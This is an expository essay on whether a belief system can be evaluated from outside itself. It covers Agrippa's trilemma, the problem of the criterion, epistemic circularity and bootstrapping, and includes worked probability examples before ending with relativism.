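# Can a belief system be evaluated from outside itself? The regress of perspectives

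## Why does stepping back to judge one's own beliefs lead to a regress?

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and the grounds for belief. One of its oldest problems is how anyone can check a whole set of beliefs, such as a religion, a scientific theory or one person's entire picture of the world. Checking requires standards of evidence, which the person checking must get from somewhere. If she asks why those standards are good, she seems to need a further check, and then another. Greek sceptics had turned this difficulty into a method of argument by the second or third century CE, and philosophers still disagree about how serious it is.

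Suppose a woman reads in her newspaper that a bridge in her town is unsafe. She has caught the paper in errors before, so she looks up the council's inspection report, which agrees with the article. Then she wonders whether the inspectors are reliable. She also notices that she has been treating agreement between two sources as a sign that both are right, which would be a mistake if the journalist copied the inspectors' figures. She can check both the inspectors and her assumption about agreement, but she will have to rely on a further source and a further habit of weighing sources to do so.

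Someone who asks whether a bridge is safe is asking an object-level question, which is about the world. If she then asks whether she compares sources well, she is asking a meta-level question, which is about her own beliefs or methods. She answers both from a perspective, or standpoint, which is a body of beliefs together with the concepts and standards of evidence she uses to judge beliefs. The regress of perspectives is the series that arises because she can also judge whatever standpoint she judges from.

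In ordinary life she reasonably stops after a step or two, because she doubts almost none of her other beliefs. The trouble starts when someone questions all of their beliefs at once. In *The Inevitability of Skepticism*, Talvinen (2009) connects this trouble with what Thomas Nagel called the view from nowhere, a picture of the world and of one's own place in it that doesn't depend on any particular standpoint. He also quotes Barry Stroud, who pointed out that a person who asks whether she knows anything at all about the external world cannot answer by citing something she knows about it. By contrast, the woman with the newspaper could use the inspection report because she wasn't doubting inspection reports at the time.

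### The argument and its three endings

Set out in steps, the regress argument runs as follows.

1. To judge a perspective, a person needs standards.
2. Standards always belong to some perspective.
3. So her standards belong either to the perspective she is judging or to a different one.
4. If they belong to the perspective she is judging, she is testing it by its own standards, and a bad perspective might pass such a test too.
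5. If they belong to a different perspective, she can ask what makes that one fit to judge, and the argument starts again at step 1.

Someone might object to step 2 that the rules of logic hold whatever anybody thinks. Perhaps they do, but the regress concerns a person's reasons for relying on one rule rather than another, and those reasons are part of her outlook even if the rule is not.

Suppose someone keeps asking whether the standpoint from which she judges her beliefs is itself sound. Her chain of standpoints can take only three forms. It can stop at a standpoint she hasn't judged, return to one she has already used, or continue through new standpoints forever, so that she never finishes. This is Agrippa's trilemma, the claim that every chain of reasons stops at an assumption, runs in a circle, or goes on forever.

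Agrippa's trilemma is named after an ancient sceptic, but the classic text is by a later one, Sextus Empiricus. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead to suspension of judgement. Two give reasons for doubt, namely that people disagree about the matter and that things appear differently to different observers. The other three block attempts to answer that doubt. Suppose the dispute is about something perceived with the senses. If one side appeals to something else perceived, that needs confirming too, and the regress begins. If it appeals to something grasped by thought, philosophers dispute that as well, and going back to the senses for support would be circular.

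The remaining option is to assume something without argument. Sextus objects that an opponent can assume the opposite with equal right. He adds that if assuming something were enough to establish it, we could assume the conclusion itself instead of arguing for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that Sextus described his own school of sceptics, the Pyrrhonists, as people who have found no decisive reason either way so far and who go on looking. They did not conclude that knowledge is impossible, a claim he attributed to a rival school, the Academics. The trilemma does not show that any belief is false, so the inspectors may be right about the bridge, and the woman may be right to trust them.

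The German philosopher Hans Albert gave the trilemma its best-known modern version in 1968. He named it after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair. Albert held that no chain of reasons can provide a guaranteed foundation, and that someone who gives up wanting one may stop where she likes, provided she stays ready to reopen the question. In *The problem of the justification of a theory of knowledge*, a history of these arguments, Floridi (1993) objects that Albert treated the trilemma only as a difficulty about the basis of our knowledge, when it applies equally to theories about knowledge, including Albert's own principle of critical examination. The objection seems fair, since one can also ask for reasons to accept a rule about when to stop asking for reasons.

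### The problem of the criterion

Sextus had a companion argument about the criterion, the Greek philosophers' term for whatever a person uses to tell truth from falsehood. Philosophers disagreed about which criterion was right. They needed an accepted criterion to settle the dispute, but they couldn't have one until the dispute was settled. Montaigne revived the argument in the sixteenth century. He wrote that we need an instrument to judge appearances, a demonstration to verify the instrument, and an instrument to verify the demonstration, and so we are on the wheel. Floridi thinks Montaigne probably took the argument from a Latin translation of Sextus printed in 1562.

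The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm brought the puzzle back into current philosophy. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) borrows Descartes's comparison between sorting beliefs and sorting apples. People can easily sort good apples from bad ones because they already know how a good apple looks, feels and tastes, but they have no such agreed mark for good beliefs. A person could look for a good method of sorting beliefs, but some methods are bad, so she would need a method for choosing methods. She might reply that science and common sense have proved themselves by producing good beliefs. But to say that, she must already be able to recognise good beliefs, and a sceptic will then ask why she needs the method.

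The difficulty is how to tell whether a belief is true, not what the word "true" means. Talvinen separates a definition of truth from a criterion of truth. A person may understand what it means for a bridge to be unsafe and still have no way of telling whether it is.

Chisholm reduces the problem to two questions: "What do we know?" and "How are we to decide whether we know?" Answering either one seems to require answering the other first. He identifies three possible responses.

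Methodism begins with a criterion and uses it to work out what we know. Chisholm's example is John Locke, who held that a credible belief must bear the right relation to sense experience. Chisholm objects that it is arbitrary to begin with such a broad rule. He adds that this rule excluded good beliefs along with bad ones, because under David Hume's strict application of it, people could know about their present sensations and hardly anything else, not even that there are trees and houses.

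Particularism, the answer Chisholm prefers, begins with particular things that people know and works out criteria from them. When faced with a theory on which he could not know that he had a hand, G. E. Moore held up the hand and rejected the theory. Starting from such cases, Chisholm arrives at rules such as that we should trust the senses unless something about the occasion gives us a reason for suspicion. He compares this procedure to the way Aristotle fitted the rules of logic to arguments.

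Scepticism, as he uses the word here, is the view that since each question has to wait for the other, nobody can answer either.

Chisholm chooses a side but admits that he cannot defend it to anyone on the other two: "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." The particularist assumes that we can know particular things without first having a method, and the methodist assumes a criterion. The sceptic's assumptions are less obvious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, he assumes that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and that questions without independent answers have no answers at all.

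Chisholm's positive argument for particularism is that we do know many things, but this already assumes particularism, so it doesn't break the three-way tie. When the philosopher Robert Amico pressed him on this, Chisholm replied that particularism at least allows epistemology to make progress, and that the problem has no solution. His reply gives us a reason to work as particularists, but little reason to think the results will be true.

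His case against the sceptic also looks incomplete. It works against someone who asserts that nobody can answer the two questions, but Sextus's sceptic doesn't assert this. He takes the demand for reasons from the people he is questioning. Talvinen similarly notes that the demand is our own, since we already think that claims to knowledge should come with good reasons. So an ancient sceptic may escape the charge of begging the question, but he then has no verdict to offer and cannot tell the woman with the newspaper that she is wrong to trust the inspectors.

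Coherentists offer an alternative to Chisholm's three answers. They begin with beliefs about particular cases and beliefs about criteria together, and adjust each in light of the other until they all cohere. In effect, they reject the sceptic's second assumption, since they hold that two questions may be answerable together even if neither is answerable alone. This is probably closer to what careful people do than either of Chisholm's alternatives to scepticism, but the later views of its own defenders are discouraging. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Cling proposed a coherentist answer in 1994 but had given it up for a sceptical one by 2009, and Michael DePaul, who worked out another version, came to agree with Chisholm that every response begs the question. One continuing worry is epistemic circularity, which means defending a source of belief with premises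 that come from that same source.

### When an endless series does harm

An infinite regress doesn't always refute the view that produces it. Every natural number has a successor, so the series never ends, but nobody treats this as an objection to arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares this with the claim that every event has an earlier event as its cause. The two series have the same structure, but we have evidence that the past is finite and no evidence that the natural numbers are.

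Some regresses do seem bad in themselves, and the same article explains why with an example. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the last lender supplied the sugar and is now a bag short, but if it never ends, Anne has a bag that nobody has given up. On this account, a regress is bad when each member can only pass on what it received from the next. If a standpoint borrows all its authority to judge from the standpoint that approved it, then an endless line of approvals contains no authority.

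One reply is that whether the regress is harmful depends on what the chain was supposed to explain. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, writing about things that depend on other things for their existence, argues that an endless chain can explain why each member exists without explaining why anything exists at all.

Peter Klein defends infinitism, the view that justified beliefs need an endless supply of reasons. He holds that each reason must have a further reason behind it, but denies that it gets its power to support a belief from that further reason. On his view, one proposition can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other sufficiently probable.

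A small calculation, in the spirit of work by Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson, shows how an endless chain might still yield something definite. Suppose each claim in the chain has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim is true and 0.2 if the next claim is false. Writing P₀ for the probability of the claim at the start and P₁ for that of the next one,

P₀ = 0.9 × P₁ + 0.2 × (1 − P₁) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P₁.

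The same equation links P₁ to P₂, and so on without end. Each step back multiplies the influence of the remote claim by 0.7, so after ten steps it can shift P₀ by less than three percentage points (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). As the chain lengthens, P₀ approaches 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. The starting claim gets a definite probability even though no claim in the chain is assigned an unconditional probability at the start.

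This answers the complaint that an endless chain can never produce a result. It is less help to someone who wants to judge her whole outlook, because she needs a basis for the figures 0.9 and 0.2, and if she doubts her way of weighing evidence, she will doubt the figures too.

The woman also has a limited lifetime, so if she had to complete every check before relying on the first, she would never find out about the bridge. But she need not worry about the length of the series if a further check only has to be available when she has a particular doubt.

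### Four things an evaluation might be for

If the harm in a regress depends on what one wanted from it, then a person's purpose in evaluating a belief system matters. She may want to prove the system right, find faults in it, improve it, or compare it with a rival. People tend to conflate these aims, but the regress affects each differently.

Proof is the form of evaluation most vulnerable to the regress. Anyone who wants to prove a belief system correct without taking anything on trust has to justify the standards used in the proof, then whatever supports those standards, and so on.

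Finding a fault seems to require less. If the inspection report gives the bridge one load limit on page 3 and another on page 9 without explaining the difference, the woman can tell that one of the figures is wrong without knowing anything else about bridges. She still relies on a little logic and on having read the pages correctly, so she has not stepped outside every standpoint, though how much that matters is debatable.

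To improve her system of beliefs, a person needs some idea of what counts as better. She can correct one belief while relying on the others, then correct another. Even after many corrections, she may not be able to tell from them alone whether she is getting closer to the truth or only making her errors more consistent with each other.

How well rival views can be compared depends on what the people who hold them agree on. Two engineers who disagree about a bridge will probably accept the same load test. But when people disagree about what counts as a test, the choice of standard may decide which view wins. Some philosophers have concluded from this that relativism is right, meaning that truth itself varies with the standpoint.

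## Can a way of forming beliefs show that it is itself reliable?

A person's standpoint includes her ways of forming beliefs, such as looking, remembering and reasoning. To judge the standpoint as a whole, she has to ask whether these are reliable, and she seems to have only these same methods to check them with. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought such a check absurd. He wrote that when a man's honesty is in doubt, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. But people do test their eyesight by looking at things, and some learn that they need glasses. So a source of belief can at least give evidence against itself, though it is harder to say whether it can give evidence in its own favour.

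### A track record for the senses

The most obvious way to defend the senses is to point to their record. William Alston examined this argument in detail in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He counts a source of belief as reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. The argument takes a large, carefully chosen sample of beliefs that people formed through their senses, and runs roughly like this.

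1. On one occasion, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree in front of him, and there was a tree in front of him.
2. On another occasion, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was a goldfinch outside the window.
3. The list goes on in the same way, and 97 per cent of the beliefs in the sample turn out to be true.
4. Therefore sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

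Each entry in the list reports a belief and a fact. Somebody had to look to establish the fact that there was a goldfinch, so the list relies on the perception it is meant to test. A camera would not help, since somebody would have to look at the photograph. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could work out where a goldfinch must have been, much as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it, but the ecologists would still have built that science from observations.

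Less direct arguments meet the same difficulty. People who trust their senses can predict and control events, and different observers usually agree about what is in front of them. These facts seem to count in favour of the senses, but people used their senses to discover them, by watching how the predictions turned out and listening to what other observers said.

Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are probably all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

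The track-record argument has what Alston calls epistemic circularity. The person compiling the list of trees and goldfinches assumes in practice that perception is reliable every time she fills in the second half of an entry, although the list never states this. If a critic kept asking why she was entitled to those entries, she would eventually have to answer that her senses are reliable. This differs from the most familiar kind of circularity, logical circularity, in which the conclusion is also one of the premises, so anyone entitled to the premises doesn't need the argument.

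Such an argument can't persuade someone who really distrusts her senses, because she would reject the premises too. But most people trust their senses without ever having considered whether they are reliable, and Alston thinks the argument can turn this tacit trust into an explicit belief supported by reasons.

He goes further and holds that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose that a perceptual belief is justified as long as it comes from sense experience in the usual way and nothing tells against it. A woman can then be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her without first being justified in believing that her senses are reliable, even though she relies on their being so. She can use justified beliefs like this one as premises and infer from them that her senses are reliable.

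Some philosophers reply that a person does have to establish beforehand that her way of forming beliefs is reliable. Alston answers with a regress argument of his own. If having the right sort of experience is not enough without a justified belief that such experiences are a good guide, then one can ask why the experience and that further belief are enough together, and demand another belief about the pair. At some point it must be enough to meet a condition without also showing that the condition is a good one, and Alston sees no reason to allow this later but not at the start.

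Reliabilism is the best-known theory that allows this kind of argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* defines its simplest form as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it yields a high proportion of true beliefs, and the believer does not need to know that it does. So if perception and induction are in fact reliable, the premises about trees and goldfinches are justified, and so is the conclusion drawn from them.

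Alston does think the circularity prevents the woman from showing that she is justified in trusting her senses if she has to defend every premise. She cites her evidence, which includes the belief about the tree. To defend that belief, she cites the principle that perceptual beliefs are justified when nothing tells against them. But on Alston's view this principle holds only if perceptual beliefs are mostly true, so to defend it she has to cite the reliability of her senses. Her conclusion is now one of her premises, and the argument is logically circular after all. Alston compares beliefs to things tied down with ropes. A person can tie down any one of them firmly, but she can't also tie down every rope she uses.

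Alston insists that this limits only the ambition to defend everything at once, not what people can know. But his defence of circular arguments applies only if the source in question is reliable, and in his 1993 book *The Reliability of Sense Perception* he admitted that this offers little to anyone who wants to know which sources to trust. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, then crystal-ball gazers can use a track-record argument to show that it is. He wrote that to be told this about the senses is to receive "a stone instead of bread".

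The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds the passage puzzling, since Alston had already granted unconditionally that the argument can show perception to be reliable. It suggests that "show" has two senses: a person may show something by having a good argument with justified premises, or by convincing an audience that doubts it. Alston's argument might succeed in the first sense even though a doubting audience would concede only the conditional statement. This distinction probably removes the contradiction, but the crystal-ball gazer can draw it too, and from her own perspective her argument looks exactly like Alston's.

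### The petrol gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel turned this worry into an objection to reliabilism. His example is a driver called Roxanne, whose petrol gauge is reliable, though she has no reason to believe either that it is or that it isn't. She has no other way to tell how much petrol she has. In Michael Titelbaum's account, each time she looks she thinks that the gauge reads full, that the tank is full, and that the reading therefore matches the contents of the tank on this occasion. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) discusses a version in which she does this for ten days, credits the gauge with a perfect record and concludes that it is reliable.

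She reads the dial accurately, the gauge reliably shows the level in the tank, and induction from a good sample is reliable too. So reliabilism seems to imply that she is now justified in believing that her gauge works. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping and thinks she has obviously learned nothing about the gauge. If he is right, reliabilism is wrong.

Barnett shows that we can't easily solve the problem by letting Roxanne trust the individual readings but forbidding the final inference. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings and moves between them at random. The chance that it would be right ten times in a row is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If Roxanne were entitled to believe that it had been right ten times, she would have excellent evidence that it was reliable. Barnett concludes that she goes wrong on the first day, when she believes the reading without any reason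 to think the gauge is reliable. She never observed ten matches, and she would have recorded a match whatever the needle had done.

Richard Fumerton had already objected to this style of argument in 1995. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!", he wrote, and he said the same of memory and induction. He thought that if a theory of justification allows this, we have a powerful reason to reject the theory. His objection rests mostly on an intuition, though many philosophers share it. In *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, Fumerton (2025) concedes that there is also a case for the opposing view, since a legitimate method ought to be usable for any purpose, including certifying itself. He argues that a satisfying answer is available only where the higher-level justification adds nothing to the assurance the person had at the lower level. Self-certification would then be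 harmless, but it would not help someone who wanted more assurance than she started with.

Other philosophers think the fault lies in the argument's power to persuade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Markie argues in *Easy Knowledge* (2005) that a circular argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion, but need have no other fault. This explains the case of the doubtful witness well, but Roxanne's case is harder to explain. Nobody in her story doubts the gauge. She just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and most people feel that she still doesn't know after watching the dial for ten days.

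Reliabilists can also try to refine their theory. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, blames the problem on too crude an understanding of "reliable". To reply this way, a reliabilist has to find something unreliable in Roxanne's procedure even though each step usually leads to the truth.

### Too easy or impossible

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory, not just reliabilism, on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, notes that theories on which a perceptual experience directly justifies a belief face it too. On all these views, a person can first gather facts about the world and then use them to learn that her sources are reliable. Cohen objects that this makes knowledge about reliability far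 too easy to get.

The alternative is to require that she know a source is reliable before she can learn anything from it. That brings back the problem of the criterion. She has only a few sources, so she must soon check one using another that is itself unchecked, and she ends up knowing nothing. So Cohen presents epistemologists with a dilemma, since knowledge comes too easily without the requirement and scepticism follows from imposing it.

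Reid had tried to avoid both outcomes. He thought people know that their faculties are reliable through common sense, without inferring it from anything. But common sense is then another source of belief, and if people need to know that it is reliable, they must apparently learn this from common sense too. They would be like followers who believe a guru is reliable because he says he is. Using his own pronouncements to build a track record would be a poor way to check him, and simply taking his word seems even worse.

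Ernest Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, and a person can have it without any opinion about the source. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent picture of one's sources and why they are reliable. On his view, people begin with animal knowledge of trees and goldfinches and use it to work out that their senses are reliable, which turns their earlier beliefs into reflective knowledge. This reasoning is circular, but Sosa thinks the circle is harmless because each part of the picture supports the others.

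Cohen and James Van Cleve object that this is still too easy. Roxanne could follow Sosa's route by taking the same steps as before. She would acquire animal knowledge of the fuel level and, by inference, of the gauge's reliability, and if the two fit together well enough, she would have reflective knowledge of both. The proposal renames the stages of her reasoning without changing what she does. Van Cleve reaches the opposite conclusion to Fumerton's and accepts easy knowledge in order to avoid scepticism.

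Sosa's distinction captures a difference between someone whose eyes happen to work and someone who also understands roughly how they work and when they fail. The second person can use that understanding to avoid relying on colours seen under a sodium lamp. Whether it adds any support for the claim that her eyes work depends on how she acquired it, and in particular on whether her inquiry could have had a different result.

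### What a self-check can detect

A little probability makes this condition precise. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that a witness is honest, a credence being a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. She asks him whether he is honest, and he says yes. An honest man would certainly say so, and in this example a dishonest one would too. Bayes's rule gives her new credence by dividing the probability that he is honest and says yes by the total probability that he says yes:

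(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

She has learned nothing about his honesty. Roxanne likewise learns nothing about her gauge's reliability from her ten days, because her procedure would have produced a perfect record whether the gauge was good or broken.

Now suppose she has a thermometer and is equally unsure whether it is reliable. She dips it repeatedly into the same bath of water, kept at a steady temperature, and sees whether the readings agree. Let reliable thermometers pass this test 95 per cent of the time, and unreliable ones 30 per cent. If hers passes, her credence that it is reliable becomes

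(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76.

If it fails, the same calculation gives about 0.07. Apart from her eyes and her belief that the bath stayed the same, she has used only the thermometer's own readings, and she has still learned something about it. So Reid's comparison with the dishonest man doesn't cover every case of self-checking, because a source can support its own reliability if an unreliable source would have been less likely to pass the check.

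However, the test cannot detect a stable bias, because a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high will still give consistent readings. Suppose the woman begins with a credence of 0.5 that her thermometer is accurate, 0.3 that it is erratic and 0.2 that it has a stable bias, and suppose biased thermometers pass as often as accurate ones. After one pass, her credence that it is accurate rises to about 0.63, but her credence that it is biased also rises, to about 0.25. Further passes can only reduce her credence that it is erratic. However many times she repeats the test, her credence that the thermometer is accurate will never go above 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. To distinguish an accurate thermometer from a biased one, she would need something else, such as melting ice or a second thermometer with different faults.

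Eyesight is similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman pointed out that if vision went wrong at random, it would give people so many inconsistent beliefs that they would stop trusting it. So the fact that a table looks much the same from one minute to the next is some evidence against random error, but not against a systematic error that distorts every look in the same way. Touch provides a further check, but only on errors that the two senses don't share.

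Barnett shows that a bare claim to be reliable can be some evidence of reliability. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor who thinks an islander is equally likely to be either asks whether he is a knight, and he says yes. A knight was certain to say this and a fool had only an even chance of doing so, so the visitor's credence that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But suppose the islander might also be a knave, who always answers wrongly, and the visitor starts with a credence of 1/3 in each possibility. The answer "yes" then raises the visitor's credence in knight and in knave to 0.4 each and lowers it in fool to 0.2. The visitor has more reason to think the islander is either always right or always wrong, but no more reason than before to trust his answers.

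Barnett uses such cases to build a partial defence of self-checking. He argues that it is a mistake to believe a questionable source about anything without some prior reason to think it reliable, and that believing it about itself is no worse than believing it about anything else. If people may rely on their own faculties without such a reason, though not on gauges or strangers, then they may also use those faculties to check those same faculties, and the circularity adds no further problem.

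The answer now depends on whether a person's faculties differ from a gauge in the way Barnett needs. Reid denied that they do, because he held that all reasoning in favour of our faculties already relies on them. Barnett thinks they do differ, though in this paper he only sketches what would follow if he is right. The two certainly differ in practice, since Roxanne can stop looking at her gauge but can't stop reasoning while she decides whether to trust reasoning. But her inability to do without reasoning is hardly evidence that it leads her to the truth.

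### Using logic to defend logic

Logic may look like an exception, because its rules don't depend on anyone's eyesight. In 1895 the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, published a short dialogue that makes trouble for this idea. A tortoise tells Achilles that he accepts two statements:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

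The tortoise does not yet accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to force him to. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then adds D, that if A, B and C are all true then Z must be true. The tortoise grants that too, still without accepting Z, and Achilles keeps adding statements of the same kind to his notebook.

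Achilles' mistake is to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. However many premises the tortoise accepts, he still has to draw the conclusion. If Carroll is right, reasoning always involves some rules that the reasoner simply follows, and anyone who tries to justify those rules will probably have to follow them in doing so.

The rule that Achilles needed is modus ponens, which allows a person who accepts "p" and "if p then q" to infer "q". Someone might defend it as follows. Suppose that "p" and "if p then q" are both true. Given what "if" means, if they are both true then "q" is true. So "q" is true. The last step uses modus ponens, which makes the defence rule-circular. Barnett defines rule-circularity as defending a rule of inference partly by reasoning in accordance with that rule. The argument isn't logically circular, because the rule isn't one of its premises, but someone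 who doubted the rule would have no reason to take the last step.

In a 2001 paper on whether there can be objective reasons for belief, Paul Boghossian argued that such a defence can nevertheless succeed. But bad rules can be defended in the same way. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk". One of its rules allows a person to go from any statement "p" to "p tonk q", and the other from "p tonk q" to "q". With these two rules she can prove anything, including that the rules for "tonk" never lead from truth to falsehood.

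Boghossian answered by restricting which rules a person may use before she has defended them. She may use a rule if being disposed to follow it is part of having the concept involved. He thought that someone who never inferred by modus ponens would not have the concept "if", so she could not even ask whether the rule is sound. The rules for "tonk" give it no coherent meaning, so nobody is entitled to use them.

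Timothy Williamson objected that understanding a word doesn't require accepting any particular rule for it. In 1985, for example, the logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens involving conditionals nested inside other conditionals. McGee may have been mistaken about the rule, but it would be strange to say that he didn't understand the word "if". Even if Boghossian is right about concepts, a reasoner still has to judge which of her concepts are defective, and she will use logic to do so.

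### Where to stop

If some things have to go undefended at any given time, a person needs a way of choosing them that doesn't let her exempt whatever she happens to believe. In his last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like the hinges on which a door turns. In his view, leaving certain things undoubted is part of what an inquiry is, and not just a result of having too little time to investigate everything. For example, a chemist who checks a measurement does not also wonder whether her laboratory existed yesterday.

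Wittgenstein seems to have held that hinges can be neither known nor justified, perhaps because he didn't think of them as true or false. That is hard to accept for a statement such as "sense perception is reliable", which looks like an ordinary claim that could be wrong. Crispin Wright therefore proposed in 2004 that hinges are true or false, and that people have a special kind of warrant for them, which he called entitlement. A person has this warrant by default, without having to gather evidence, because she could not inquire into anything without such commitments.

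Wright agrees with the sceptic that a person needs a warrant for trusting her senses before they can give her justified beliefs. But he holds that this warrant doesn't come from any source, so nobody can ask her to check the source first. Sosna (2021) argues in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* that an epistemically circular argument will vindicate almost anything if the standards for its premises are weak, and becomes logically circular if those standards demand evidence of reliability. Like Wright, he responds by giving a role to justification that doesn't consist in evidence.

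Duncan Pritchard replied that Wright had shown only that trusting the senses is practically rational. A sceptic can agree that people would be paralysed without that trust, and even recommend that they carry on as usual, while still asking whether there is any reason to think the trust is correct. Alston had run into the same difficulty. In 1993 he defended established ways of forming beliefs by arguing that people could give them up only with great difficulty, if at all, and that any replacement would also lack a noncircular defence. By 2005 he had given up that argument. Entitlement also may not deal with Roxanne's kind of reasoning. Once someone is entitled to trust her senses, nothing in Wright's account seems to stop her from using the track-record argument to claim that she has evidence as well as entitlement.

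A crystal-ball gazer might claim that she too is entitled to trust her source. But Wright denies that a person is entitled to a commitment she has sufficient reason to think false. If the gazer predicts rain and then sees a dry street through the window, she has such a reason. She can avoid this only if she distrusts what she sees, or consults the ball solely about matters that nobody can check. So entitlement can exclude a bad source, as long as its claims overlap with those of other sources she trusts.

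The American philosopher Nelson Goodman preferred an account of justification with no fixed stopping place. In a 1955 book, he asked what justifies the rules of induction and answered, like the coherentists, that rules and inferences are justified by being adjusted to fit each other. People amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. In 1971 John Rawls applied the same method to principles of justice and named the result reflective equilibrium. He later distinguished a wide version, in which a person goes beyond making her existing views consistent and considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

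Goodman knew that this was circular and considered the circle virtuous. His account convincingly describes how logicians and moral philosophers work, but as an account of justification it has a well-known problem, which Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised in 1980. Some people believe that a roulette wheel is more likely to come up black after a run of reds. They bet accordingly, and they endorse the general rule when someone states it. Their rule and their practice agree, yet the inference is bad. This is another form of the thermometer's stable bias. The wide version does better because it requires the gambler to consider probability theory and the records of actual wheels, but she has to judge those with the habits of inference she already has.

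The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from that last fact. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), he treats questions such as "Should I trust my brain?" as ordinary questions, and asks how well his brain works in practice and on which kinds of problem. He uses his brain to answer because he has nothing else to use. But he distinguishes this from stopping at an assumption, which means declaring that it must be accepted without further examination. Someone who follows his advice keeps examining the assumption with all of her present intelligence, even though that intelligence depends on it, and changes any principle she finds faulty.

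This looks like a licence for circular reasoning, and Yudkowsky discusses the charge at length. A sheet of paper could say that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first claim supports the second, but nothing explains how the writer could have learned the mass of a helium atom. For the brain there is at least the beginning of an explanation, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures whose expectations were hopelessly wrong. He also observes that people who lose their religious faith do so without first emptying their minds. While they still believe, they notice that their prayers go unanswered or that a story doesn't make sense even on its own terms.

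This account persuasively explains how people find mistakes in an outlook they still hold, but it is less helpful for showing that an outlook is right. Yudkowsky himself imagines beings who expect that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, and when someone asks why they persist, they reply that their method has never worked before, which is an excellent reason by their standards. They too are using their whole minds to examine their minds, and they still conclude that their mistaken method is sound.

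Yudkowsky would say that human beings differ from these creatures because natural selection shaped human brains. But he learned about natural selection through observation and induction, so his argument is epistemically circular in Alston's sense, and it can justify his trust in his brain only if his brain is good enough. He accepts that his justifications run in a loop. He also admits that he has no formal test for telling a respectable loop from the sheet of paper, and that someone determined to reason in a circle will call her circle a reflective loop. The thermometer example suggests a partial test, which is whether the loop could have produced evidence against the thing it examines. The sheet fails this test, because no reading of it by its own rule could count against it. But people have used their eyes, with the help of a ruler, to discover that their eyes misjudge the lengths of lines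 with arrowheads at the ends.

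## Does the lack of a neutral standpoint make truth relative?

Relativists about truth hold that truth varies with standpoint. Epistemic relativists say the same about justification, meaning that evidence supports a belief only relative to some set of standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, the philosopher Steven Hales argues that when people disagree with no neutral way to settle the matter, relativism is the most viable non-sceptical conclusion.

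In its simplest form the argument has three steps.

1. Everyone judges from some perspective.
2. So nobody can show, from outside every perspective, that one is more correct than another.
3. So no perspective is more correct than another.

Step 2 is about what people can show, while step 3 is about how things are. To get from one to the other, the relativist needs the extra premise that one perspective can be more correct than another only if someone could show this from outside them all. That premise is far from obvious. If a chest of coins sinks in the deep ocean and two sailors disagree about whether it held an odd or an even number, one of them is right even though nobody will ever settle the question.

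Step 3 also seems to judge every perspective at once, since calling them all equal requires the same neutral standpoint as calling one the best. In *Knowledge from a Human Point of View*, Crețu and Massimi describe Natalie Ashton's distinction between non-neutrality, the claim that nobody can rank perspectives independently of any system, and equal validity, the claim that all rankings of them are equally correct. Ashton thinks a sensible relativism asserts only non-neutrality. But then a relativist may rank perspectives as long as she admits that she does so from her own, and many of her opponents would admit the same.

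The inference is appealing partly because it confuses the standpoint a person judges from with the thing she is judging. "The town hall is on the left" may be true when a woman walking north says it and false when a man walking south does, because it is about where the building stands in relation to the speaker. An engineer and a lorry driver may come to believe "The bridge will bear a ten-tonne lorry" in different ways, but whether it is true depends on the bridge's steel. A relativist has to show that the truth of the claim about the bridge also depends on the standpoint of the person making it.

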